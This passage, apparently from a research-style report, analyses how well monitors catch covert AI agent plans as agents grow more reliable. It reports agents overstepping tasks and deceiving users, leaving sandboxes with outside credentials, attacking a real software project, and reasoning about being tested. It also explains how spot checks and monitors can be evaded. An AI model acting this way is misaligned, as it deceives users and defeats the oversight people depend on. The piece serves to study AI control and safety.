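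The 45% is the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed, not the rate at which the monitor fails. The other 55% presumably includes attempts that didn't work as well as those the monitor flagged. Suppose earlier models got out in 20% of their attempts and the monitor flagged a quarter of those successes. They would have succeeded unnoticed in 15% of attempts. If a newer model got out in 60% of its attempts and the monitor again flagged a quarter of the successes, that rate would be 45%. The whole increase would come from the model failing less often, even though the monitor was as good as before.

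The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions, as expected if those attempts took more steps. If a five-step attempt goes unnoticed 45% of the time, a 25-step attempt with the same risk per step goes unnoticed about 2% of the time. Complex actions may also be more conspicuous, which would raise g for each step. Either effect would make complicated plans easier to catch, but would help the monitor little when a short plan is enough.

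Test awareness has risen too. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Hobbhahn reported rates of about 1% to 21% in 2025, though on other tests. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A developer that measures q in tests may therefore get the wrong figure for ordinary use, where agents could write more or behave differently.

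According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its own reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

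### METR's 44 incidents

Tests in which researchers tell a model to misbehave provide little evidence of what agents do unprompted. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR collected cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

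In 25 of the incidents, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if companies applied it.

Companies do not always apply it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The list also contains only cases that somebody found, so a successful attempt to erase the evidence would probably not be on it. Even if the 44 were a random sample and included no such case, the true share could be as high as about 7%. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

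In a test described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher acting in place of an AI got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

That reassurance assumes that a model has to write notes, as the researcher did. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing, which weakens the assumption. But that is still a long way from planning, without notes, something that took a person weeks of work inside the company.

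### The risk rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Until August it had rated its models' alignment risk as very low, but it raised the rating because the summer's incidents had left it less certain.

Part of the case for Mythos 5.2 is that it seems much less inclined to overstep than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

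This measures what the model tends to do, whereas AISI's 45% shows what it could do when told to try, so the two results are compatible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had already suggested in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios and behaved perfectly in those. Since it overstepped in 3.1% of scenarios overall, it would have overstepped in 78% of the rest. That is very unlikely, because a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily decided that it is. But a low overall rate is much weaker evidence when the model is suspicious nearly all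 the time.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also warned in its August report that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe. If so, there is less reason to be confident that they can't exploit gaps in that oversight.

Anthropic argues that each new model's risk is low by listing what has changed since the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly and that this weakens some of its supporting claims, but says its conclusions still hold because other evidence supports them. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but fears that this method lets Anthropic dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being true. Ten releases that each cut the slip rate by a fifth would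 together cut it almost tenfold, yet no single release would seem to justify redoing the argument from scratch.

### What pulls the other way

Better monitoring can raise g more than q. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming most of its work. A monitor that watches what an agent connects to can notice an unauthorised act even if the agent makes no mistakes. Raising g from 0.2% to 0.5% would bring a flawless agent's chance of hiding a 200-step plan back down to 37%. Getting better at catching slips would not lower that chance, because a flawless agent makes none.

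Agents are also taking on longer jobs, which leave more to inspect. If an agent has to keep up a deception throughout a job, making the job ten times as long cancels a tenfold fall in the slip rate. AISI found that models struggle to keep content out of very long reasoning, which suggests that length still makes concealment harder.

But a plan that needs 200 covert steps still needs only 200 when the job around it gets longer. If a reviewer has time to read 100 steps chosen at random, about 20 of the steps they read in a 1,000-step job would be covert. In a 100,000-step job, they would most likely see none. Longer jobs therefore help developers who can afford to have AI monitors read every step, but make things worse for those who rely on spot checks.

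Training agents to attempt covert action less often may be the strongest way to offset their growing reliability. If a 200-step plan now stays hidden 37% of the time, greater reliability can multiply the number of successes by at most 2.7, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The rate at which the model left its sandbox fell more than twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the tendency to attempt covert plans fell that much, successful ones would become rarer even if every remaining attempt went unnoticed.

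Greater reliability most helps long plans that an unreliable agent could almost never keep hidden. A 1,000-step plan has a 0.7% chance of staying hidden at a slip rate of 1%, and a 61% chance at 0.1%. That is about a ninetyfold increase, far more than a twelvefold fall in attempts would offset.

Models of the same period can also differ greatly in how often they take harmful actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's July incident from one point in the record, with the usual safeguards off. Mythos 5 began the attack on the public software project in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. So a very capable model doesn't have to behave like Mythos 5, but a developer can't assume that the next one will behave better.

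A better-behaved model can still do more harm if it is more capable. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its skills made it better at working around restrictions. Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of METR's 44 incidents, more than any other model in the public documents METR used. This is probably partly because Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than most companies do.

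### When would deliberate harm overtake accidents?

Making fewer errors helps covert agents hide, but it also reduces accidents caused by honest agents, which greatly outnumber them. Whether this makes agents safer overall depends on how common accidents and covert attempts are now, and nobody has measured these well enough to tell.

Imagine a million jobs in which agents cause 1,000 harmful accidents and attempt ten covert plans of 200 steps each. Let accidents fall in proportion to the slip rate, and leave out the unavoidable trace:

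| Slip rate | Accidents | Covert plans that stay hidden | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.7 | the start |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.0 | 13 to 27 months |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.9 | 27 to 53 months |

Successful covert plans start to outnumber accidents just after the slip rate has fallen a hundredfold. If each successful plan does ten times as much harm as an accident, covert plans become the larger source of harm much sooner, after 14 to 28 months. If each does 100 times as much, this happens after three to seven months.

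If a successful covert plan does ten times as much harm as an accident, total harm still falls sharply as agents become more reliable, from 1,037 to 190 and then to 109, counting each accident as one unit. After that, gains in reliability hardly help, because almost all the remaining harm is deliberate. If a successful plan does more than about 270 times as much harm as an accident, total harm rises from the start, because the extra successes do more harm than the prevented accidents would have done.

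Fewer covert attempts would delay the point at which successful plans outnumber accidents. If training cut attempts from ten per million jobs to one, that point would come only after the slip rate had fallen a thousandfold, which would take 40 to 80 months at the same pace. A 0.2% chance of leaving a trace at each step would delay it less, because it would stop only a third of a flawless agent's plans.

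The table also assumes that agents attempt covert plans equally often whatever their chances. An agent that acts only when it is 90% sure of staying hidden would attempt none of these plans at a slip rate of 1%, and all of them at 0.1%. Deliberate harm would jump from zero to nine cases per million jobs, but the record would still show none, because by assumption nobody notices these cases. A trace of 0.2% would keep such an agent from ever attempting the 200-step plan, so here g matters more as a deterrent than as a means of detection.

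Many of the incidents of 2026 fall between accidents and deliberate harm. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task has acted on purpose, but often without any goal beyond the task. Deliberate harm looks rare if such cases count as accidents, but already more common than accidents in some kinds of work if they count as deliberate. These cases may not become rarer as agents get more reliable, since a more capable agent can work around more restrictions.

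The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agent and how training produced them. Without these investigations, a developer could see its incident count fall for years and not know that the remaining incidents had become mostly deliberate.
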